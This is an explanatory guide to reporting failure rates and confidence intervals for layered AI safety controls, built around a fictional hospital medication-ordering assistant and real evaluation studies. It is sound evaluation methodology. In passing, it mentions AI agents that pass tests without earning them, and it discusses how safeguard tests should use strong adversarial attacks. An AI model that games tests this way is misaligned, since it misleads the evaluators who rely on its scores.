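# Reporting evaluation results for safety-critical AI systems with layered controls and small test sets

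## Layered safety controls, small tests and the example used here

A layered AI system combines a model with several safety controls, called layers, each able to stop a harmful output or action before it takes effect. A hospital that lets a language model draft medication orders might check every draft against a database of dose limits, have a second model read it, and have a pharmacist sign it. Engineers stack controls because any single one lets some harm through, and they hope that one layer will catch what another misses. To find out whether it does, evaluators run the whole system on test cases, many of them deliberately dangerous, and count how often harm gets through. Dangerous cases take a lot of work to write and judge, so there may be only about a hundred, and a good system fails on only a handful. The reported results therefore depend on very few failures.

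The test covers the whole system rather than the model alone. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), compares the model to an engine and describes the system as the whole product around it. The guide advises evaluators to access the system as its users do, with every filter and tool in place.

Even with the same components, different settings can produce very different results. In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) compared one commercial database of drug rules with every alert switched on against the same product as hospitals had set it up. With every alert on, it scored 94% on a standard American test of whether software warns about unsafe orders. The hospitals averaged 65.7% in 2018, with individual scores ranging from 24.2% to 100%.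 A result therefore applies to a configuration, meaning the exact model version, active layers, thresholds, settings and tools that the evaluators ran.

### Kinds of layer

Some safety controls act inside the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests or putting standing instructions in its prompt, while others act outside it. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) surveys both kinds. The external controls it covers include classifiers that screen requests or outputs against a list of harm categories, frameworks that combine several such checks, and the paper's own proposal, an observer model that examines each candidate output and can block it, request another or redirect the conversation. Evaluators can turn off an external layer but not the model's training, so results for "the model alone"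 include the effect of that training.

External layers also differ in how they judge, since a rule checker applies fixed conditions and a reviewer model reads the case. *MedGuardBench* (2026), a test of patient-specific safety checks, illustrates why a hospital might want a reviewer model. In its example, 400 mg of ibuprofen is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with kidney impairment or on warfarin, a blood thinner. A rule can in principle cover this. With every alert on, the database that Co and colleagues tested scored 100% on orders that clash with a patient's diagnosis, but the hospitals using it averaged 36.1%. One likely reason hospitals switch alerts off is that doctors stop reading them. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, cite override rates as high as 95%.

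### Three arrangements

Layered controls are simplest to evaluate when every layer receives every output. The test then records each layer's verdict on each case, so anyone can work out afterwards what would have happened without a given layer. This arrangement is also the most expensive to run.

Many production systems instead run the layers in sequence, so a later layer receives only what the earlier ones let through. *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration for Multimodal Document Generation in Payments Dispute Defense* (2026) describes one such pipeline, in which a model drafts a document and separate services then check it for personal data and unacceptable content. The later layer's record covers only the material that reaches it, which may well be the hardest. Its usefulness depends on how often it misses harmful outputs that the first check also missed, as *Dependable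 Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. Its accuracy on harmful outputs in general does not measure this.

A third arrangement, the cascade, saves money by sending only uncertain cases to a later layer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. Its first layer is a probe, a small classifier that scores each request using the internal activations of the model it guards. Requests that score at or below a lower threshold count as harmless, those at or above an upper threshold count as harmful, and only those in between go to a language model for a verdict. With about 8% of requests going to the language model, the cascade had a lower error rate than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide.

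The weak point of a cascade is a harmful case that the first layer confidently clears, because no later layer receives it. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports this failure in its first design, where a classifier decided which requests needed defending and sent 116 of 300 harmful ones to an undefended model. Its later design treats every request and inspects every response. *HydroJEV* (2026), a screen for attacks and faults in water networks, keeps a cascade but makes it harder to dismiss a case. In one version, a "benign" verdict from the fast screen stands only if a separate check agrees, and everything else goes to a reviewer model.

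A system's safety controls can also change while its name stays the same. In Utah, an AI service called Doctronic renews prescriptions, and human doctors review every order during the first phase, as Perrone reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) for the Associated Press. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. From then on, the system calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. Results from the first phase therefore describe a system with more human review than patients in the last phase will get.

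### Why the tests are small

Hazards are rare in ordinary cases. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) started from the records of 200,000 English patients, of whom 8,326, or about one in 24, met at least one of ten indicators of unsafe prescribing. A random draw of 300 records would have contained about a dozen such patients. The team instead drew 100 from the flagged group and 200 from the rest, and an experienced clinician reviewed the 277 that remained after exclusions. Manual review was not feasible for repeated runs or other models, so the team built an automated scorer for those.

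Judging takes even more work when the question is how harmful each possible action would be. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 real consultations and 1,000 variants. The test required 29 physicians and 12,747 ratings, three for each of 4,249 possible actions. They did this because, they argue, expert review of a sample of outputs cannot systematically detect the rare, severe failures that matter most.

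Small test sets are also common outside medicine. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) observe that specialised tests with high-quality labels often have tens to hundreds of examples per task, and cite a set of 510 annotated contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. Medication tests can be smaller. *SafeMed-R1* (2026) compared a medical model with junior doctors on 30 short cases, rated by two senior clinicians and a pharmacist. The hospital test that Co and colleagues used has 10 to 14 fictitious patients.

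A small test set can leave it unclear whether a large difference in scores is real, as the study by Ong and colleagues illustrates. They wrote 91 prescribing errors into 40 cases, 29 of them capable of serious harm, and compared a language model, a pharmacist and the two together. The pharmacist working with the model averaged 61% accuracy, against 46% for the pharmacist alone, but the differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant.

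### The example

The hospital in this example is fictional, and so are its assistant and all the numbers.

Clinicians type requests, and a language model drafts the medication orders. Two layers each check every draft. The rule checker compares it with fixed rules on doses, allergies and interactions. The reviewer, a second language model, reads it alongside the patient's record. The system releases a draft only if neither layer blocks it. A blocked draft goes to a pharmacist, and the model doesn't redraft it.

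The test has 120 hazardous requests and 200 ordinary ones. The hazardous requests come from 30 scenarios, such as a doctor asking for ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin, each worded in four ways. Varying the wording is worthwhile because when Wu and colleagues changed details of their cases without changing the right answer, every model they tested did worse.

The model drafts each order once. The evaluators store the 320 drafts and replay them through four configurations: the model alone, the model with each layer separately, and the model with both. Any difference between configurations therefore comes from the layers, not from random variation between drafts. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) used a similar design, comparing five levels of strictness on the same recorded tasks. Replay can't show what the model would write if a failed check sent it back for another attempt, as could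 happen in the payments pipeline. The fictional assistant gets only one attempt, so this limit doesn't apply here.

It is also worth confirming that each layer ran on all 320 drafts. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a software release gate that finished in 48 seconds and reported a pass with no false positives, although neither of its false-positive checks had run. The engineers fixed the gate by making it show the number of cases next to the verdict.

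A failure is a hazardous test case in which the whole system lets a harmful output or action through. A miss is a harmful output that one particular layer fails to stop. With both layers on, the failures are the drafts that both miss, called joint misses. (Pharmacists use "near miss" to mean an error that staff catch before it reaches the patient, as *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* explains. A near miss is therefore a success for the layer that caught it.) A false alarm is an ordinary, harmless request that the system blocks. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides which outputs count as harmful.

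| Configuration | Failures, out of 120 hazardous requests | False alarms, out of 200 ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 36 (30.0%) | 4 (2.0%) |
| Model with rule checker | 12 (10.0%) | 12 (6.0%) |
| Model with reviewer | 9 (7.5%) | 15 (7.5%) |
| Model with both layers | 5 (4.2%) | 22 (11.0%) |

None of the 5 failures in the last row was severe. On its own, the model writes a harmful draft for 36 of the 120 hazardous requests and refuses or writes a safe draft for the other 84. It also refuses 4 ordinary requests, so the first row has false alarms even though no layer is on.

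Both columns matter because a system can avoid all failures by blocking everything. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical question-answering system with a drug-safety check that originally ran only on writing tasks. Extending the check to every task lowered the score on 50 samples by 13.8 points, because the model began refusing educational requests that merely mentioned a drug.

The percentages in the table are observed rates, meaning the share of failures or false alarms in this test. The full system's observed failure rate is 5/120, or 4.2%. The hospital wants to know the true failure rate, which is the share of failures among all cases of the kind the test samples. The two rates can easily differ. If the true rate were 5%, a test of 120 unrelated cases would produce six failures on average, but three or nine would not be unusual. An interval around the observed rate expresses this uncertainty,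 provided the evaluators choose a method that works for small counts.

Published figures often come with much less information than the table gives. Doctronic publicly claims that its AI agrees with human doctors 97% of the time and that no patient has been harmed. Nonalgorithmic, using data Doctronic reported to the state, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests, and that both reviewing physicians disagreed with it on 13 renewals with safety concerns. Nobody can tell how these figures relate without knowing which requests the 97% covers.

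"The system failed on 4.2% of cases" is the same sort of sentence. Someone who has only that sentence cannot answer any of these questions:

- What kind of cases? The 120 were all hazardous, so 4.2% is not the share of the hospital's daily orders that go wrong.
- Which configuration did the evaluators run, and is it the one the hospital will use?
- With only five failures, how far from 4.2% could the true rate be?
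- How bad were the five, and how much comfort is there in finding no severe ones among 120?
- Do four wordings of one scenario amount to four cases? Had the developers already tuned the system on them?
- Who decided which drafts were harmful, and how often is that grader wrong?
- Is 4.2% better than the hospital's present practice, and how many ordinary orders did the system block to achieve it?
- How much did each layer contribute, and do the two tend to miss the same drafts?

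## Stating what the failure rate counts

A failure rate is a claim with five parts: the event that counts as a failure, the unit the evaluators count (a request, a scenario, a conversation, an attempt), the units they include in the denominator, the wider population of cases the rate should describe, and the configuration they ran. Changing any of the first three changes the number even if the system and the test stay the same. With both layers on, the hospital's assistant let five harmful drafts through. Two scenarios failed in two wordings each and a third failed in one, so all of these figures are correct:

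| What the evaluators count | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among all requests, hazardous and ordinary | 5/320 | 1.6% |
| Failures among hazardous requests | 5/120 | 4.2% |
| Severe failures among hazardous requests | 0/120 | 0% |
| Scenarios that fail in at least one wording | 3/30 | 10.0% |
| Scenarios that fail in all four wordings | 0/30 | 0% |
| Harmful drafts that both layers miss | 5/36 | 13.9% |

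The rate in the first row is the least useful because it depends on how many ordinary requests the evaluators happened to write. With 2,000 of them instead of 200, it would drop to 0.2%. The rate in the last row covers only the two layers and leaves out how often the model itself avoids harmful drafts.

Drug regulators call a full specification of this kind an estimand, the exact quantity a study aims to estimate. *Estimand framework and intercurrent events handling for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2025) explains that the international guideline ICH E9(R1) gives an estimand five attributes: the population, the treatment, the outcome, the figure that summarises the outcome, and the handling of "intercurrent events", such as a patient stopping the drug halfway. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies the idea to AI trials,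 with researchers defining the estimand before they collect data. Otherwise, they could choose the row they prefer from a table like the one above.

Guidance for other AI tests has more gaps. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover safeguard testing or the interpretation of results in its best-practice document on automated evaluations.

### Which harms count

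In the example, a severe failure is one that could cause death, lasting injury or a stay in intensive care. A moderate one would require extra treatment or monitoring, and anything less is minor. Three of the five failures were moderate and two were minor, so the rate for moderate harm or worse is 3/120, or 2.5%.

The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of model. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 orthodontic questions to five language models. Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained something unsupported, but only 65 (13.0%) contained an error that could change a patient's treatment. Many of the others cited references that the researchers couldn't verify. The models' rates ranged from 73% to 100% on the first count and from 10% to 16% on the second, where no two models differed significantly once the researchers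 corrected for making several comparisons. (They don't conclude that the models are equally safe, since the test had only a 56% chance of detecting a gap of the size they observed.)

They also drew the severity boundary themselves, after their main analysis. When they tried six versions of the boundary, the first rate was between 2.1 and 7.9 times the second. A report should therefore include its definitions and the count in each severity class, so that readers can draw the boundary elsewhere.

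Evaluators can grade the severity of the test cases as well as the failures. In the study by Ong and colleagues, at least one pharmacist and one physician graded the harm that each planted prescribing error could cause, and a third expert settled disagreements. The study could therefore report separate detection rates for the 29 serious errors. The language model alone caught 52% of them, and pharmacists working with it caught 66%.

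Without that step, "no severe failures in 120 cases" could describe a test in which severe harm was possible in only ten cases. The fictional hospital chose only scenarios where a wrong order could do severe harm, so all 120 cases belong in the denominator.

### Requests, scenarios and repeated attempts

The per-request rate measures how often a hazardous request leads to a harmful order. A pharmacist might care more about what share of known dangers can get through at all, which is the per-scenario rate of 10%. That rate depends on how many wordings of each scenario the evaluators tried. If they had written 20, more scenarios would probably have failed at least once, so evaluators should report the number of wordings with the result.

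The choice of unit can change a reported rate substantially. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages do. Its figures on suicide, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, are harder to compare because the user figure counts explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs. There is good reason to judge whole conversations in this area because, as OpenAI notes in a later post, the signals can be spread across several messages.

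Counting errors per small unit of text can also make them look rare. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites work by Asgari and colleagues, who checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written clinical notes and found invented content in 1.47% of them. If errors occurred independently at that rate, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one.

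Repeated attempts raise the same problem. The evaluators had the assistant draft each order once, but a clinician who gets no usable order may type the request again. If every hazardous request had an independent 4.2% chance of failure on each attempt, the chance of at least one failure in five attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.042)^5, or about 19%. If five of the requests always failed and the other 115 never did, the rate would stay at 4.2% regardless of the number of attempts. The evaluators can't distinguish between these cases with only one draft per request.

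In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found this problem in published comparisons of attacks on language models. One study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. It in effect counted a success for the newer method if any of 392 responses to a request was harmful, but counted only one response per request for the older method. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is 98%.

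The researchers then ran their own test on 100 requests. As they made the model's output more random, the single-response rate stayed near 20% at most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose. More requests had moved from practically no chance of success to a small one, which hardly affects the average but adds up over many attempts. Evaluators therefore have to run the repeated attempts, because they can't calculate the rate for several attempts from the average for one.

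### Cases that drop out

Some test cases produce no usable result. Suppose the reviewer model had timed out on six of the 120 hazardous requests, none of them among the five failures. Dropping the six would give 5/114, or 4.4%, and counting them as failures would give 11/120, or 9.2%. The right choice depends on what the live system does after a timeout. If it withholds the order, the timeout isn't a failure and the rate stays at 5/120. If it releases the order on the rule checker's approval alone, the evaluators should grade that order like any other. Rerunning the case until the reviewer answers would measure a different system from the one the hospital uses, unless the live system also retries.

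A safety test should also count refusals of hazardous requests in the denominator as successes, because refusing prevents the harm, even if a safe alternative would have been more helpful. Suppose the model had refused 40 of the hazardous requests. An evaluator who dropped them because there was no order to grade would overstate the failure rate as 5/80, or 6.3%.

Researchers have long dealt with this problem in medical tests. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) distinguishes a missing result from an uninterpretable one, such as a blurred scan, and from an intermediate one, which is valid but neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. Leaving out the intermediate results can make a test look too accurate, because the clear-cut patients remain. In one sample of diagnostic studies that the paper cites, only a third adequately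 reported how often inconclusive results occurred and how researchers handled them. The same bias could easily affect the hospital's test, since a long, complicated patient record is probably more likely both to cause a timeout and to conceal a hazard.

Faults in the scoring tools can also have a large effect on the failure rate. Allaf and Ozcan counted 449 answers as containing unsupported content, 78 of them only because an automated citation lookup had failed. Excluding those 78 lowered the rate from 89.8% to 74.2%. The researchers published both figures.

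### This test or all similar cases

To convert the 4.2% into the share of all orders that go wrong, the hospital would need to know how common hazardous requests are. If they made up 2% of orders and failed at the same rate as in the test, about one order in 1,200 would be a failure. The equal failure rate is doubtful, because people who write safety tests tend to look for difficult cases. OpenAI, for example, chooses test conversations that are likely to go wrong, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

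Even among hazardous requests, the failure rate could describe either the 120 in the test or all requests like them. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues draw this distinction for AI benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST. They define benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential similar questions.

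Generalized accuracy needs wider intervals because chance enters twice. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) describes a benchmark as a sample on two levels: questions drawn from a population, and answers drawn from the range that a model might give to each question. Let *n* be the number of cases and *k* the number of attempts at each. Let *B* be the variance between cases in their chance of failure, and *W* the average variance between attempts at the same case. If the cases are unrelated, the variance of the observed rate is

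- *W*/(*nk*) as an estimate for this fixed set of cases;
- *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*) as an estimate for the population they came from.

More attempts per case shrink *W*/(*nk*) but not *B*/*n*, which only more cases can reduce. If the assistant always gave the same answer to the same request, *W* would be zero, and the hospital would know its failure rate on these 120 requests exactly. A different 120 requests could still produce a different number of failures, such as two or nine.

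With one attempt per case, *B* and *W* add up to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the failure rate. For the full system this sum is about 0.04, which gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points for the population. That figure is probably too low, because it treats the 120 requests as unrelated when four of them share each scenario. For the fixed set, the standard error is between zero and 1.8 points, and one attempt per case isn't enough to narrow that range.

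Keller and colleagues tested the distinction on 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, shows wider intervals for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

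The researchers got narrower intervals for generalized accuracy by using a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. This method requires more assumptions about the data, but it also separates variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question. NIST illustrates this with two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. On questions about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about logical fallacies, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question. Extra attempts per question would therefore help more on the fallacy task, while extra questions would help more on the table task.

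The hospital can use both quantities. When it updates the software, it can rerun the same 120 requests to see whether old failures have returned, and for that purpose only the fixed set matters. When it decides whether to put the assistant on the wards, it is concerned with future requests and should use the wider interval. That interval assumes that the test cases resemble a random draw from the population, but nobody drew the 30 scenarios at random. Allaf and Ozcan also used hand-picked questions, and they limited their statistical conclusions to the 100 they had used. A hospital that has to make a decision must draw conclusions beyond its test scenarios, but it should describe how it chose them and state that the interval doesn't account for any bias in the choice.

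### What kind of claim the test supports

The configuration an evaluator should run depends on the claim they are testing. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates claims about what a system can do, how well its safeguards hold, and whether it outperforms another system. All three depend on the "harness", OpenAI's word for the prompts, tools, memory and control logic that surround a model during a test.

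For a capability claim, evaluators should use the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably assemble. The report should describe the harness, the tools, any guidance on getting the best out of the model, and the budget in tokens, cost and time. It should also explain why the setup is a fair proxy for the claimed capability. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute that OpenAI cites, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. When performance is still rising at the limit, as it was in those tests, the score applies only to that budget and is a lower bound on what the model can do.

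Testers should evaluate a safeguard claim using the strongest credible attack from the kind of adversary the claim covers. The report should disclose the behaviour or attack under test, the exact safeguards that were on, how the testers tried to defeat them, the harness they used and how much effort they were allowed. An attack that is too weak makes the safeguards look better than they are, while allowing an unrealistic amount of effort can exaggerate the danger. The hospital's test used 120 requests from clinicians acting in good faith, with one attempt at each. It supports a claim about honest mistakes but provides almost no evidence about an employee who keeps rewording requests to obtain opioids.

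Comparing two systems requires the same tasks, scoring and budget for both, and either a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance. The report should disclose all of these, along with the cost and any known limitations. The hospital's comparison of four configurations meets the main conditions because all four worked from the same stored drafts.

The kind of claim also determines how to count a refusal. Refusing a hazardous request is a success in a safeguard test, but in a capability test it hides what the model could have done. OpenAI therefore wants reports to state how many results were compromised by refusals.

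Configuration names can mislead readers. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate simulated control rooms, has ten optional guardrails and a baseline, G0, with none of them active. G0 still includes a fixed action classifier and a simulated human who approves actions according to rules. The benchmark's documentation explains this and warns that G0 is not a system with all defences off. Someone who saw only "no guardrails" in a results table would assume that all defences were off.

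### When a layer refers the case to a human

So far, each layer in the example either allows a draft or blocks it. Many real layers can also refer the case to a human. Suppose the hospital's reviewer could do this, and the pharmacist could then release the draft unchanged. Suppose also that 8 of the 31 harmful drafts the two layers stopped were referred rather than blocked. The system still has 5 failures (4.2%) if a referral counts as a catch, but 13 (10.8%) if it doesn't.

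In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) evaluated layers that check the actions of AI agents. On 560 actions that should have been blocked, one language model answered "review" 47 times. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those answers counted as catches and 9.8% if they counted as misses, and the choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. Yang had no data on whether a human would be available to review the actions, so the study reports every result both ways.

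For medical tests, *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends the stricter approach of showing indeterminate results separately from positive and negative ones, then counting them all as errors when calculating accuracy. Under this rule, the hospital would count a referral as a miss if the draft was harmful and as a false alarm if the request was ordinary. This guards against overstating accuracy, but Stahlmann and colleagues cite work in which the rule produced substantially biased estimates. It would also count referrals as errors even when an excellent pharmacist was on duty to handle them.

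A particular hospital's failure rate probably lies between the two figures. If its pharmacists caught 46% of the referred drafts, in line with the unaided pharmacists in the study by Ong and colleagues, about four of the eight would get through, and the failure rate would be roughly 8%. Pharmacists who know which draft to look at should do better, unless the system refers so many drafts that they approve them by habit.

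The report can give the three counts (5 released, 8 referred, 107 with no harmful order released or referred) and both rates. It should add who receives the referrals, at what hours, and what the system does if nobody responds. If the system releases an order after its referral goes unanswered for 30 minutes, all eight referrals are failures on a night shift without a pharmacist.

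## Confidence intervals for a handful of failures

The full system failed in 5 of 120 cases, a rate of 4.2%. A good 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2% to 9%, so the true rate could be less than half the observed rate or more than twice it.

The 95% means that if many hospitals ran tests like this one and computed their intervals in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Nobody can tell from a single test whether its interval is one of the 5% that miss. The common reading, that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying inside the interval, requires a Bayesian analysis, which starts from an assumption about how likely each rate was before the test.

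The interval also accounts only for chance in which cases were selected for the test. It does not account for grading errors, even if the grader misjudged half the drafts. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of protective interventions by language models, warns that its intervals do not support conclusions about the models in other situations, because every response concerned the same scenario. The formulas below also treat the 120 requests as independent, so they probably understate the hospital's uncertainty.

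### Four formulas

Let *x* be the number of failures, *n* the number of cases, *p̂* = *x*/*n* the observed rate, and *z* = 1.96, the value for 95% confidence.

Most textbooks teach the normal-approximation interval, also known as the Wald interval. It extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate:

*p̂* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

The method relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve. The hospital's standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so its interval is 0.6% to 7.7%.

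The Wilson interval, from 1927, also uses a bell curve, but it takes the standard error from each candidate true rate *p* instead of from the observed rate. A candidate belongs in the interval if the observed rate is within 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of it. Solving for the two extreme candidates gives:

(*x* + *z*²/2)/(*n* + *z*²) ± *z*/(*n* + *z*²) × √(*np̂*(1 − *p̂*) + *z*²/4)

For the hospital, the centre is 6.92/123.84, or 5.6%, and the interval is 1.8% to 9.4%. The centre is above the observed 4.2% because the formula in effect adds about two failures and two successes to the data. The Agresti–Coull interval approximates this by hand: it adds two of each, then applies the textbook formula, giving 1.6% to 9.7%.

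The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its upper limit is the true rate at which a test would produce *x* or fewer failures only 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which it would produce *x* or more only 2.5% of the time. Software finds both from the beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. If B(*q*; *a*, *b*) is the point below which a share *q* of the Beta(*a*, *b*) curve lies, the interval is:

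B(0.025; *x*, *n* − *x* + 1) to B(0.975; *x* + 1, *n* − *x*)

For the hospital this gives 1.4% to 9.5%.

The Bayesian version most often starts from a uniform prior, which treats every true rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the test. After the test, the probabilities follow a Beta(*x* + 1, *n* − *x* + 1) curve, and the middle 95% of that curve is the interval:

B(0.025; *x* + 1, *n* − *x* + 1) to B(0.975; *x* + 1, *n* − *x* + 1)

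The result is 1.8% to 9.4%, the same as Wilson's to one decimal place. Statisticians call this a credible interval, and it does allow direct statements of probability. For example, there is a 57% probability that the hospital's true failure rate is below 5%. That figure depends on the prior, so a Bayesian report should name the prior it uses. Before any testing, a uniform prior implies a 90% chance that the system fails on more than 10% of hazardous requests. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight near 0% and 100%, gives an interval of 1.6% to 8.9%.

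Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, points out that the Clopper–Pearson and uniform-prior intervals are closely related. For 5 failures in 120 cases, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit equals the uniform-prior lower limit for 4 in 119, and its upper limit equals the uniform-prior upper limit for 5 in 119. The Clopper–Pearson interval is slightly wider because it in effect discards one failure when computing the lower limit and one success when computing the upper limit.

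### Where the normal interval breaks down

The normal interval is symmetrical around the observed rate, but a low failure rate has much more room above it than below. For the hospital's 3/120 rate of moderate harm or worse, the normal interval is −0.3% to 5.3%, which includes impossible negative rates, whereas Wilson's is 0.9% to 7.1%. According to Bowyer and colleagues, the normal interval's lower limit falls below zero whenever the observed rate is less than 1/(1 + *n*/*z*²). For 120 cases this threshold is 3.1%, so one, two or three failures produce a negative lower limit.

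The normal interval has zero width when there are no failures, because the formula estimates the standard error from the observed rate, and when *p̂* is zero, *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) is also zero. For the hospital's severe failures, the interval is 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that 120 cases are enough to rule out severe failures. The width is also zero when every case fails. In *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors by language models, a failure rate of 100% on 180 cases would have had a normal interval of 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval is 97.9% to 100%. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which counts how often AI agents pass tests without earning it, uses Wilson intervals because many of its rates are close to zero.

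Even when the limits look reasonable, the interval can miss the true rate far more often than 5% of the time. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated its coverage exactly and found that it jumps as the true rate changes. With 100 cases, coverage is 95.2% if the true rate is 10.6%, but 91.1% if it is 10.7%. The jumps occur because the number of failures must be a whole number. When the true rate moves just outside the interval for one possible count, every test with that count becomes a miss.

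The same calculation for a test of 120 cases shows how much this could matter to the hospital:

| Method | 95% interval for 5/120 | Coverage if the true rate is 3.9% | Coverage if the true rate is 4.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.6% to 7.7% | 94% | 85% |
| Wilson | 1.8% to 9.4% | 95% | 97% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 1.4% to 9.5% | 97% | 97% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 1.8% to 9.4% | 95% | 94% |

The normal interval for two failures ends at 3.96%, so it contains a true rate of 3.9% but not one of 4.0%. About 9% of tests would have exactly two failures, which accounts for the drop in coverage. The hospital doesn't know its true rate, so it can't know whether its "95%" interval has only 85% coverage.

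### The dispute over small test sets

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended the normal approximation at a time when many AI evaluations reported no uncertainty. Miller treats the test questions as a random draw from a much larger pool and calculates the standard error from the central limit theorem. He recommends that researchers print the standard error in brackets beneath each score, along with the number of questions, so that readers can add and subtract 1.96 standard errors to get a 95% confidence interval. Anthropic, Miller's employer, repeats this advice in *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), its summary of the paper.

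Miller says the formula needs "a large number of questions" and suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000. That number comes from a different problem, detecting a difference between two models. Under Miller's assumptions, 969 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time. However, Miller applies the formula to a coding test with 164 questions in one example, and doesn't say how few are too few.

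Bowyer and colleagues (ICML 2025) accept these methods for benchmarks with thousands of cases but reject them for those with fewer than a few hundred. They tested the methods on simulated data, for which the true success rate is known. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%, and for each rate generated 200 test sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 cases), or 80,000 test sets in all. They then computed intervals by each method at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate.

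The normal and bootstrap intervals fell well short of their stated coverage on the smaller test sets. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing cases from the test's own results. The Wilson and uniform-prior Beta intervals came close to the stated coverage at every size, while the Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider and exceeded it. All the methods got closer to their stated coverage as the test sets grew.

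With three test cases and every true rate equally likely, 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes are also equally likely. Half the test sets are therefore all successes or all failures, and their normal intervals have zero width. As a result, the 95% normal interval contains the true rate only about 50% of the time. With ten cases, it does so about 77% of the time.

The design favours the Bayesian method somewhat, because the simulated rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. The researchers checked this by drawing the rates from three other distributions. The Bayesian intervals became too wide on very small sets, but this problem shrank quickly as cases were added. The researchers also fixed the true success rate at 50%, 80% and 95% and found much the same pattern. The 95% check is the closest to the hospital's situation, because it corresponds to a 5% failure rate.

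Their real example is a 20-question test of tool use, in which language models had to spell out words using 26 tools, one for each letter. For several models, including GPT-4, the normal interval extended below 0% or above 100%, or had zero width. A model with 19 correct answers out of 20 would get a normal interval of 85% to 105% and a Wilson interval of 76% to 99%.

Later simulations support Bowyer and colleagues on this point. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compared methods on tests of 15 to 100 cases, using artificial data and random subsets of real benchmark results. Arawjo recommends Wilson intervals for a single pass-or-fail rate and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 cases. Arawjo also prefers reporting intervals to reporting standard errors, which assume a bell curve and encourage overconfidence. However, Arawjo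 disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about how to compare two systems.

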